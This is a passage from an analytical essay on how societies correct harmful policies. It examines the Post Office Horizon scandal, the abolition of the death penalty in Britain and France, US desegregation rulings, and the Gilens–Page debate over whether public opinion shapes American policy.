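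Fujitsu, however, held the evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert at her 2010 trial, but he could not get all the Horizon data he asked for. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic research project on AI in criminal justice, objects that the presumption that computers work correctly leaves defendants to prove the computer wrong.

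The legal presumption that computers are reliable does not fully explain the convictions. In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist who writes Post Office Scandal knows of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anybody quoted it. Section 69 had also been a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a Marks & Spencer store detective's word that the shop's tills were working, and a Fujitsu engineer would have made a far more impressive witness for Horizon. Still, according to Greenberg's *Government Interrogates Use of Computer Evidence in Court*, the government believes that the wrongful convictions exposed the presumption's limitations.

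Judges could trust computer evidence without citing any rule. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill* includes a debate in which one peer described a woman who defended herself and told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong. The judge dismissed the idea "completely out of hand". A rule that made the prosecution prove its software reliable might at least have forced him to consider her explanation.

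### Bates, the accountants and the engineer

Alan Bates ran a post office in Llandudno, Wales, until 2003, when the Post Office ended his contract after he refused to accept liability for a shortfall. It never prosecuted him, which made it easier for him to complain in public. In May 2009 the IT trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. That autumn Bates and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which let people who had each believed they were alone compare their experiences.

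James Arbuthnot, a Conservative MP with a convicted constituent, led a group of MPs who pressed for an outside review. In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. The firm's 2013 interim report found no system-wide failure, but disclosed two faults that had affected 76 branches. The accountants became more critical as they examined more cases. By 2015 the Post Office was dismissing them and ending its mediation scheme for complainants. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine received a threatening letter from the Post Office's top lawyer around the same time.

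The Post Office also insisted that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. If someone could, a shortfall was much weaker proof that the sub-postmaster had taken the money. Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon at Fujitsu from 2001 to 2004, told the BBC programme *Panorama* in 2015 that engineers had changed branch data without the sub-postmasters knowing. He repeated this under oath when Bates and 554 others took the Post Office to the High Court.

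A commercial funder paid for the claim in return for a share of any winnings, and the Post Office had to disclose documents, as DuPont had done. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case and asked the judge, Sir Peter Fraser, to step down, alleging bias, but he refused. In March 2019 he ruled that the contract obliged the Post Office to act in good faith, and that it could not assume a shortfall was the sub-postmaster's fault. In December he found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that faults had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

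The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £58 million. Legal costs and the funder's share took most of it (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*), leaving the claimants about £20,000 each on average.

Fraser's findings did not clear anyone, because only a criminal court could quash a conviction. A Crown Court quashed the first six in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more and called the prosecutions an affront to the public conscience, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon or disclose what it knew. The judges upheld three others because they thought those convictions did not depend on Horizon.

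### Ten million viewers

ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama, on the first four evenings of January 2024. More than 10 million people watched it that week. Over a million signed a petition asking the government to strip Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, of an honour, and she gave it up. On 10 January, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to clear the sub-postmasters. Parliament passed it on 24 May.

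By the usual count, courts had quashed 93 convictions before the broadcast, or about 30 a year since December 2020. If there were 900 in all, quashing the remaining 800 or so at that pace would have taken more than 25 years. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed several hundred in one day. The exact number is uncertain, partly because the usual totals appear to include Scottish cases, which the Scottish Parliament handled in a separate Act.

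The courts were slow partly because each person had to appeal. Many wanted nothing more to do with judges, and some had died. In December 2023 the government's advisory board on compensation, which included Arbuthnot, recommended clearing everyone. Ministers had this proposal before the drama aired and might have adopted it eventually. But overruling the courts in hundreds of cases at once was a drastic step for Parliament, and it probably cleared some people who had stolen money. It is hard to believe that ministers would have taken that step within weeks without public anger in an election year.

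Before the drama gave the case a mass audience, a few dozen campaigners, lawyers, journalists and MPs had exposed the faults, won in the High Court, obtained a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, and persuaded the government to pay compensation. Yet about nine in ten of those convicted still had a criminal record, and the compensation schemes had paid only about £150 million. By the end of September 2026 they had paid £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Payments were already growing before the drama, so it cannot account for the whole increase.

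The viewers had not uncovered any new facts. Their anger led to action so quickly because a judge had already settled the facts and officials had a remedy ready. Computer Weekly had been publishing much of the story for almost 15 years, and *Panorama* had shown part of it on national television in 2015 without comparable effect. Political scientists have studied how sudden bursts of attention can end long periods of inaction, but nobody could have relied on a television drama to cause one.

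### The inquiry, the money and the rule

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports his finding that senior and junior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Williams saw a "real possibility" that the scandal had led 13 people to take their own lives, and he criticised the Post Office for being needlessly adversarial over compensation. He left the question of blame to five further volumes. In July 2026, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that they were still some months away.

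Criminal charges are further off. The police had been investigating possible perjury since 2020, but Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* dates the national operation to May 2024, after the drama. The operation's commander wants nearly twice as many investigators and aims to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

The government has settled 87% of the Horizon claims it has received, and people with quashed convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply. Fujitsu had not paid victims anything directly by July 2026, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. The Post Office still uses versions of Horizon and has extended the contract to March 2027.

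The presumption about computers has survived. In May 2022 the Ministry of Justice told Parliament that it had no plans to review it. In January 2025, a year after the drama, the ministry asked for evidence on whether to change it for software-generated records, including those from AI systems. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed replacing the presumption with a scheme to test such records, but withdrew their amendment. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Arbuthnot, by then a peer, telling the House that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He pointed out that France, Germany and India all require more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and that their courts still function. Viewers of the drama had seen innocent people go to prison and wanted them cleared, but few can have had strong views on the law of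 evidence.

### Why so many authorities were wrong together

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned against commissioning an independent review, because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and might then have to halt its prosecutions. The Post Office also came to treat convictions that rested on trust in Horizon as a reason to trust it. After Misra's conviction that October, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped it would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

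In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known about faults and failed to mention them in his evidence. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon data, but the convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The National Federation of SubPostmasters, which should have spoken for the accused, also defended Horizon while depending on Post Office funding.

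The courts, the Post Office and the federation got nearly all their confidence in the system from Fujitsu, though to an outsider they looked like several authorities reaching the same conclusion. Suppose four bodies each have a one in ten chance of wrongly trusting a system. If each checks for itself, all four will be wrong one time in 10,000. If three of them repeat what the fourth told them, all four will be wrong one time in ten. The Post Office case was much closer to the second situation. Jurors heard the same assurances and made the same error. Roll had seen the system from inside, and Second Sight and Fraser could examine records that the juries never saw.

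The Post Office used another accounting program, Capture, in some branches from 1992 to 2000. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll found that it was probably faulty too (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*). The government now compensates people who lost money because of it, but the 2024 Act did not clear people convicted on evidence from Capture, who must appeal individually. The Post Office opposed the first of these cases to reach the Court of Appeal.

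## Reforms made against majority opinion: the death penalty and school segregation

In 1965 Parliament stopped the hanging of murderers although about 70% of the British public wanted to keep the death penalty. By contrast, an angry public supported Parliament when it cleared the sub-postmasters in 2024.

### Hanging in Britain

Parliament had already restricted the death penalty in the Homicide Act of 1957, which kept hanging only for some murders, such as shootings, killings during a theft and the killing of police officers. A Royal Commission had earlier spent four years on the question and concluded that nobody could sensibly separate murders that deserved hanging from those that did not. The Commission's objection proved right, because the Act spared poisoners, whom many people thought the most cold-blooded murderers. By the early 1960s, Britain was hanging about two people a year.

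In December 1964 the Commons backed a bill by Sydney Silverman, a Labour backbencher, by 355 votes to 170. The Lords passed it the following July. It suspended hanging for murder for five years, after which the old law would return unless both Houses voted to make the change permanent, which they did in December 1969.

Most of the public still supported the death penalty. In a Gallup poll of February 1965, 70% wanted to keep it and 23% wanted to abolish it. In July 1966, two months after a court gave the child murderers Ian Brady and Myra Hindley life sentences, 76% wanted it back. Duncan Sandys, a Conservative MP, brought the Commons a petition with more than 800,000 signatures.

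In *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty)*, the UK Parliament's record of the 1969 debate, the home secretary, James Callaghan, disputed a newspaper headline that 84% backed hanging. Only 29% wanted it for all murders, while 55% wanted it for some, an approach the Homicide Act had tried without success. His point was fair, but just 13% wanted the complete abolition he was proposing. He told MPs that Parliament sometimes had to "act in advance of public opinion".

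### What protected the MPs

Wright (2010), in *Arguing for the Death Penalty*, a history of the campaign to keep hanging, shows why MPs could vote against majority opinion. The parties always allowed a free vote, in which MPs follow their own judgment, so no party had to answer for the result. Harold Wilson's Labour government favoured abolition and found time for Silverman's bill, but it had a tiny majority and did not sponsor the bill itself. In 1969 the leaders of all three main parties voted for abolition, according to The Sunday Post's *Hanging outlawed to cheers in Commons*. Voters who wanted to keep hanging therefore had no main party leader on their side, although most Conservative MPs agreed with them.

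Voters also gave hanging little attention compared with other issues. In 1959 Gallup asked people which of 22 issues might affect their vote, and capital punishment came twentieth. The campaign to abolish hanging had money, well-known speakers and a national organisation, while the bank account for Sandys's petition was often overdrawn.

Wright concludes that the public had a negligible effect on the outcome, but he thinks hanging would probably have survived if its supporters had cared as much as its opponents did. Ministers seem to have worried that supporters might start to care, since they held the final vote seven months before the deadline, with an election approaching that the Conservatives were expected to win. Callaghan also put pressure on Labour MPs, who were supposed to have a free vote, by saying he would resign if he lost.

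Later parliaments rejected every attempt to restore hanging. In July 1983 the Commons voted it down by 368 to 223, although The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain recoils from using the rope* reports a Gallup poll that month in which 77% favoured it for terrorist killings. Public support for the death penalty fell very slowly, from 74% in 1986 to 48% in the mid-2010s, according to The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain*. Even then, YouGov (2014) found 45% of Britons wanted to bring back the death penalty for murder and 39% did not.

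### France, 1981

François Mitterrand took a bigger risk, because he announced his position before an election. In January 1981 a poll in *Le Parisien* found that 63% of the French opposed abolishing the guillotine. According to the textbook publisher Nathan, Mitterrand said during that year's presidential campaign that he was against the death penalty, and abolition was one of his 110 proposals. He won in May, presumably because voters cared more about his other proposals.

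His justice minister, Robert Badinter, was a lawyer who had long campaigned against the guillotine. On 18 September the National Assembly voted for abolition by 363 to 117 (L'Echo du Mardi, 2021). Jacques Chirac, who led the largest party of the right, voted in favour, so here too the main parties' leaders held similar views.

CNRS News reports dozens of failed attempts since then to restore the death penalty. In 2007 France wrote abolition into its constitution. But a 2020 Ipsos survey found 55% in favour of bringing the death penalty back, so a correction can last for decades without majority support.

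### Two rulings that people often confuse

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that states could not segregate public schools by race. At the time, seventeen states required segregation, and their laws covered 2.3 million black children, according to Learning for Justice's *Brown v. Board*. Within days of the ruling, Gallup found that a narrow majority of Americans approved of it, 55% to 40%.

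In 1956 the Court also struck down segregation on Alabama's buses. The Weaker Party's *From the Gallup Vault* (2016) reports that 70% of people outside the South supported the decision, but only 27% of Southerners did.

Southern elections gave an incomplete picture of what Southerners wanted. In 1956 Virginians voted to let the state pay grants towards segregated private schools. An article from the time, republished by the New Statesman (2020), noted that the voters were largely white because the state had in effect disfranchised many black citizens. *Brown* therefore overrode the southern electorate partly on behalf of people whom southern officials had kept from voting.

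In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) the Court struck down laws against marriage between black and white people. Whether the ruling went against a clear national majority, as writers often say, depends on the poll question. In January 1965, Gallup found that 48% of Americans approved of laws making such marriages a crime and 46% disapproved. In 1968, 72% said they personally disapproved of marriages between white and non-white people. Many Americans evidently disliked these marriages but did not want to prosecute the couples.

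The Court was therefore in step with public opinion on the law but about thirty years ahead of it on interracial marriage itself. Approval was 36% in 1978 and did not pass 50% until the 1990s. By 2021 it had reached 94% (Gallup, 2021).

*Loving* was also much easier to enforce than *Brown*. A couple who wanted to marry needed only a clerk to issue a licence. Similarly, ending hanging required only that prisons stop carrying it out. *Brown* required thousands of school boards to reassign pupils and teachers against the wishes of most of their voters. In 1955 the Court told them to proceed "with all deliberate speed" and set no deadline.

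### Rosenberg's evidence

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg examined what the school boards did next. He collected figures on the share of black children in the eleven former Confederate states who attended school with any white children.

| School year | Black children in school with whites |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
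| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

A decade after *Brown*, almost 99 percent of black children still attended all-black schools. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then let federal officials withhold money from districts that discriminated, and a 1965 law greatly increased the money at stake. Rosenberg argued that courts have no budget or police of their own, so they can seldom bring about large social changes unless other institutions reward compliance or punish defiance. He also doubted that *Brown* had helped indirectly, because he found no lasting rise in press coverage of civil rights after 1954 and few signs that the ruling had inspired the protesters of the 1960s or the members of Congress who passed the 1964 Act.

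Rosenberg's figures show that the ruling achieved very little alone, but they also suggest that federal money was not enough. After 1964 many southern districts adopted "freedom-of-choice" plans, which let families pick a school. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that these plans produced little integration, partly because white pupils hardly ever chose a mostly black school. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected such plans where they did not work, and in 1969 it ordered districts in Mississippi to desegregate at once. The biggest jump in the table, from 32% to 86%, came right after those decisions. Rosenberg could rightly reply that judges got results only once Congress was behind them, but federal money also worked much better once judges had ruled out the easiest way of evading the law.

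Other scholars think he missed how *Brown* encouraged the civil rights movement. The historian David Garrow pointed to Jo Ann Robinson, who led a black women's group in Montgomery, Alabama. Four days after the ruling, she wrote to warn the mayor of a possible bus boycott. When the boycott began in December 1955, Martin Luther King told the first mass meeting, "If we are wrong, the Supreme Court of this nation is wrong." A year later, a Supreme Court decision ended segregation on the city's buses. Robinson's group had been complaining about the buses before 1954, so her letter does not prove that *Brown* caused the boycott. King's speech is better evidence that *Brown* gave the boycotters confidence.

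The legal historian Michael Klarman argued that *Brown* worked mainly by angering its opponents. In his account, the backlash helped hard-line segregationists win office in the South, and their police then attacked peaceful demonstrators in front of television cameras. The pictures led northern voters to support the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If he is right, the decision needed a mass movement and a national audience to take effect.

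Congress was unlikely to outlaw school segregation in the 1950s, because southern senators had blocked civil rights bills for decades. Without *Brown*, the officials who withheld federal money from segregated schools after 1964 would have had no settled constitutional right to enforce. The ruling probably brought desegregation forward, but nobody can say by how many years.

### When insulated judges did harm

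The Supreme Court, like the court that upheld the limits on lead in petrol, is insulated from public pressure because its members serve for life. Defenders of this protection most often cite *Brown*, but the Court's earlier record is a strong argument against life tenure.

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) the justices held that black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) they struck down a federal law that banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) they allowed states to segregate railway carriages, a doctrine *Brown* later had to undo. In 1918 they struck down a federal law against child labour by five votes to four.

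In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl reviewed every case in which the US Supreme Court had declared a federal law unconstitutional. He found fewer than ten that protected basic liberties, and thought they had made little difference. In about fifteen others, the Court had protected a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one, such as slaveholders against slaves or employers against workers.

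Dahl also asked how long the Court could hold out against elected politicians. He looked at 38 decisions that struck down a law within four years of its passage, when the majority that had passed it was probably still in power. Congress and the president eventually got their way in 17 of the 23 that concerned major policies. This happened because a new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in each term. Dahl concluded that the justices' views were "never for long out of line" with those of the politicians in power. The longest delay he found was over child labour. Congress first restricted it in 1916, but the Court did not allow this until 1941.

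This eased the worry about unelected judges striking down laws passed by elected representatives, which the law professor Alexander Bickel called the "countermajoritarian difficulty" (*The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*). But it should trouble anyone who expects judges to protect a minority from a determined majority.

Dahl's finding has limits. By a majority he meant Congress and the president, because reliable polls did not exist for most of the period. He counted only federal laws, so he left out *Plessy* and *Brown*, which concerned state laws. His reasoning also depends on regular vacancies, but no seat on the Court came open between 1994 and 2005, so a modern Court could resist a majority for longer. He did discuss *Brown*, and suggested that the Court can succeed when it acts on a principle that most political leaders accept but cannot get through Congress, which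 fits 1954 well.

### Whether experts led these reforms

The public knew that Britain hanged people and that Alabama kept black children in separate schools. People disagreed about whether these practices were wrong, and experts can settle that kind of question much less well than whether lead harms children.

In the British debate, Callaghan told MPs that murders in England and Wales had run at three per million people in both 1957 and 1968, so abolition had not made the rate soar. But he said statistics were not dominant in the argument. The people with the most direct experience were divided. The Police Federation and the Prison Officers' Association wanted hanging back, while a doctor who had served in prisons for 35 years thought the prospect of 20 years in prison deterred murderers just as well as hanging.

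The lawyers who won *Brown* called expert witnesses. The psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark had found that many black children preferred white dolls to black ones, and the Court cited Kenneth Clark's work in a footnote. The justices would very likely have ruled the same way without it, since their main argument was about equal citizenship.

Small groups of politicians, judges and lawyers led these reforms, relying more on the protection and powers of their offices than on special knowledge. Black parents in the South also took part by putting their names to the school lawsuits, and some lost their jobs for it.

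## Whether average citizens influence policy: the Gilens and Page study

The votes on hanging and the ruling on segregation show that officials can act against public opinion, but not how often they do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this for two decades of American federal policy. They concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence", and newspapers announced that the United States was an oligarchy. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), the political scientist Peter Enns counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this line of research, and he thinks its best-known conclusion is unsupported.

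### The data and the regression

Gilens and his assistants searched national polls from 1981 to 2002 for questions about whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. The main analysis uses 1,779 of these proposed changes. For each, Gilens estimated the share in favour among people at the 50th income percentile, whom he and Page called average citizens, and at the 90th, whom they called economic elites. The term "economic elites" overstates how rich the second group is, since a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

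Gilens also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, and whether the government adopted each proposed change within four years of the poll. It adopted 588 of the proposals, or about a third.

He and Page then used regression, which estimates how much the probability of adoption rises with one factor when the others stay the same. They scaled each factor from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.5 would mean that moving from the lowest observed support to the highest raises the probability of adoption by 50 percentage points. The standard error, in brackets, shows roughly how much the estimate could vary by chance.

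| Factor | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when all three are considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 (0.08) |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 (0.09) |

The views of average citizens, the views of affluent people, and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy well when considered alone. When all three were considered together, affluent people and interest groups kept almost all of their apparent influence, but the views of average citizens made almost no difference. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people wanted it, and 45% of the time when four in five did.

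If the model is right, a standard error of 0.08 puts the average citizen's coefficient between about −0.13 and 0.19, far below that of the affluent. But the affluent did not always get what they wanted either. The three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and the government adopted 23% of the proposals that neither income group favoured.

### Why it is hard to separate two groups that agree

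Suppose middle-income and affluent people agree on 90 of 100 proposals and disagree on the other 10. If the government listens only to the affluent and gives them what they want 60% of the time, they get their way on 60 proposals. The middle group gets its way on 54 of the 90 proposals they agree on and 4 of the 10 they disagree on, or 58 in all. If the government listens only to the middle group, the totals are reversed. If it treats both equally, each gets its way on 59.

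From outside, these three governments differ only in whether the affluent win six, five or four of the ten disputes. If a government settled every dispute by tossing a coin, the affluent would still win six or more 38% of the time.

Gilens's data are much like this. Across his survey questions, the correlation between support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles is 0.94, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns found that the two groups were within 10 percentage points of each other on 82% of the questions. Even on the remaining 18%, the correlation was 0.68.

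Percentages give a regression more information than a count of wins and losses, but they also contain polling error. Some of that error can affect both groups in the same way, as when a badly worded question pushes everyone towards yes. Gilens and Page estimated that such shared errors produced 17% of the overlap between the groups and corrected for them, which lowered the correlation to 0.78. The coefficient of 0.03 depends on that correction.

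### Bashir's simulation

Omar Bashir, then at Princeton, tested whether Gilens and Page's method could produce a near-zero estimate for average citizens even when they had real influence. He generated datasets that resembled the real one but set the true coefficient for average citizens at 0.41, more than half that for the affluent. In over 20% of these datasets, the regression still produced an estimate of 0.05 or less for average citizens.

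Gilens reran the code and found two problems. Bashir had converted a continuous outcome into a yes or no, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30 before the test began. He had then kept only datasets in which each factor alone was about as strongly related to policy as in the real data. Only about 5% of the datasets passed, and in these the average coefficient for citizens was 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave a result near zero.

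Gilens is right about the filter. If 95% of the datasets from a world with influential citizens look unlike the real data, we have reason to doubt that we live in such a world. His other change is less convincing, because real proposals either pass or fail, and removing that step made the simulation less realistic. Neither man's simulation tested the correction for shared polling errors. Enns argues that this correction is almost certainly too large and that the results depend a good deal on its size.

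### Who wins when the groups disagree

Bashir also counted the proposals on which the majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed. There were 185, about a tenth of the total, and the middle-income group got the outcome it wanted 47% of the time. In 2017 the political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien published the same split, 53% to 47% in favour of the affluent. If a coin toss decided each outcome, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time. These figures contradict the popular summary of the study, in which the rich almost always win.

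These win rates don't show that middle-income and affluent people had equal influence. Since the government adopted only a third of all proposals, a group that opposed every change would win about two-thirds of its disputes without influencing anybody. Bashir acknowledged that middle-income people were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo when the two groups disagreed. Their 47% win rate may therefore overstate their influence.

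Enns explained in 2015 why even a large difference in support between income groups might not matter much. In one of his hypothetical examples, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of affluent people want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on each question, but both put schools first. A government that could pass only one of the two measures would choose schools whichever group it listened to.

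He then asked what would happen if the government ignored the affluent and gave the middle group the influence that Gilens had estimated for the affluent. He looked only at the 18% of questions on which the groups differed by more than 10 points. For about two-thirds of these, the predicted chance of adoption stayed within the margin of error of the original prediction. He called this *coincidental representation*, meaning that people get policies they like because somebody more influential likes them too.

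### Getting what one wants and causing it

Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that he had never denied this. He distinguished a group's influence over policy from whether policy matches the group's preferences. He quoted his article with Page, where they had written that ordinary citizens often win, though as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Such beneficiaries get what they want only as long as the people who do influence policy want it too.

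Gilens also calculated that when affluent and middle-income people differed, policies the affluent strongly favoured were twice as likely to be adopted as those the middle strongly favoured. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle group had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004.

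Enns is right that most middle-income Americans had little reason to feel ignored, which may explain why they did not revolt at the ballot box. Gilens is also right that they could not rely on this. Twenty outcomes is a small share of 1,836 questions, but one of them could be a ban on a poison or a tax on an industry. We also can't infer from that number how the middle group would fare if its interests moved further from those of the affluent.

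### The problem with studying only disagreements

In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had tried to avoid the overlap by studying only proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 points. When he compared the 90th percentile with the 10th, he found that policy was clearly related to the views of the affluent (0.46) and almost unrelated to those of the poor (0.02). These coefficients are on a different scale from those in the 2014 article, but the conclusion was similar.

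Enns argued in 2026 that the method had created much of this result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data weakens or disappears when the sets are combined. The affluent supported some of the proposals more than the poor did and supported the rest less. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. But at any given level of support among the poor, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass than those in the other set. By definition, the poor also liked these proposals less than the affluent did. Combining the sets therefore mixed many proposals that passed despite low support among the poor with others that failed despite high support, which made the link between their support and adoption look weaker.

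To test the explanation, he generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups had equal influence, with a true coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's method gave coefficients of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns reanalysed the real data and allowed for the different adoption rates of the two sets, the coefficients were 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor.

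He did not conclude that the two income groups had equal influence, because in further simulations where policy followed only one group, the corrected method still gave both a coefficient of about 0.3. Since the data could not show which income group's views mattered, he combined all income groups and compared the general public with interest groups. The public had a coefficient of 3.11 (0.40), business groups 2.37 (0.36) and mass-membership groups 1.11 (0.35). These coefficients are on a different scale from the earlier ones. Because the general public includes the affluent, the result is evidence that policy follows public opinion, but not that it follows the views of middle-income citizens.

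The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much, since proposals that appealed more to the affluent still passed more often. Enns answered that this might not be an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The statistical pattern implies that such a cut was more likely to pass because the affluent supported it more than the poor did, but 83% of the affluent did not want it.

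Enns is probably right that politicians do not compare the opinions of income groups, but his own figures show that, among proposals equally popular with the affluent, those the poor liked less were more likely to pass. The preferences of ordinary affluent voters cannot explain this difference by themselves. Business lobbying, very rich donors and politicians' own opinions are more plausible causes. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires had much of the influence they detected, but their surveys could not measure such people's opinions separately.

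### Opinion and policy over time

Another approach is to ask whether policy changes after opinion does. In 1983 Page and Robert Shapiro published a study of 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, in the opposite direction in 78, and did not change in 120, with six unclear. Where policy clearly changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. Three decades later, Page and Gilens wrote that such findings appeared to be "largely or wholly spurious", because the studies had left out organised interests and the affluent.

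James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson (1995) combined many poll questions into a single measure of how liberal or conservative the public was. They found that federal policy followed this measure, partly because elections replaced politicians and partly because sitting politicians adjusted before voters could remove them. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw found a similar pattern in the American states from 1936 to 2014. Policy responded only a little each year, but the changes became large over many years. Most of the response seemed to come from officials adapting rather than from one party replacing the other.

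These studies have an advantage over Gilens and Page's, because a shift in opinion before a policy change is better evidence of influence than a match between opinion and policy. But Enns notes that rich and poor Americans usually change their minds in the same direction at about the same time, so a government that followed only the affluent would appear to follow everybody.

Direct votes avoid some of the problems with polls. Enns cites a 2013 study by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington, which compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They found no sign that poorer people were less well represented. The result may have little bearing on Congress, because it comes from a single state where voters often decide policy directly.

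### What happens to most bills in Congress

The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in 2003 and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was stronger on issues that received more attention, and it usually remained when researchers accounted for interest groups. Burstein later argued that such estimates were too high, because pollsters and researchers choose issues that people already care about.

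For *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein took a random sample of proposals in Congress. He found that the public could get what it wanted, but mainly on the few issues that attracted its attention. Most proposals drew so little activity from anybody that it could hardly have mattered, so lobbyists did not simply control the rest. Burstein thought politics might be more a struggle for attention than a battle between the public and organised interests.

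This fits several of the corrections better than the view that the public is powerful or the view that it is powerless. Congress had almost gutted the 1962 drug bill before the thalidomide story broke, and ministers had received the proposal to clear the sub-postmasters before the television drama aired. In both cases, millions of people then began paying attention to something they had not thought about before, rather than changing their minds about a question pollsters had been asking for years.

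### The European comparison

Researchers who used similar methods in Germany, the Netherlands and Norway also found that policy followed the views of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. They include Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer in Germany, Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway. Because European elections generally cost candidates far less than American ones, these results suggest that campaign money is not the only cause. Better-off people also vote more, and politicians tend to come from backgrounds similar to theirs.

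Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen disagree. They studied taxes and public spending across rich democracies instead of individual proposals, and argued in 2020 that the middle class largely gets the redistribution it wants. The findings may differ because the studies measured different things, since a middle class can protect its share of the national budget and still lose on many particular laws.

Enns's criticism applies to Europe too, because Schakel and Mathisen also studied proposals on which income groups differed. If the same flaw would produce the same result in each country, their studies cannot independently confirm Gilens's findings. The affluent might still have more influence, even if the method exaggerates it.

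### What the figures can say about corrections

Gilens's data include a proposal only if a pollster asked about it. In the 1980s no national pollster would have asked whether to limit PFOA in drinking water, because almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M knew it was there. By the time pollsters ask about a hidden harm, someone has usually noticed it and begun to prove it. The data therefore leave out the early stages, when experts and insiders contributed most to the corrections on lead, CFCs and asbestos.

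The outcomes are also incomplete, because Gilens counted only federal policy changes made within four years of a poll. That would leave out SC Johnson's decision to stop using CFCs, a jury's award against an asbestos company and a city's ban on smoking in restaurants. A campaign that needed fifteen years to succeed could count as a failure for an early poll and a success for a later one.

The polls also can't show where opinions came from. Most Americans came to believe that smoking caused cancer only after scientists had shown it. If a government then acts on that belief, a regression will count the policy as a response to public opinion and omit the scientists' role. Affluent people are on average better educated and may hear of new evidence sooner, so some of the influence that Gilens and Page attribute to money might come from experts.

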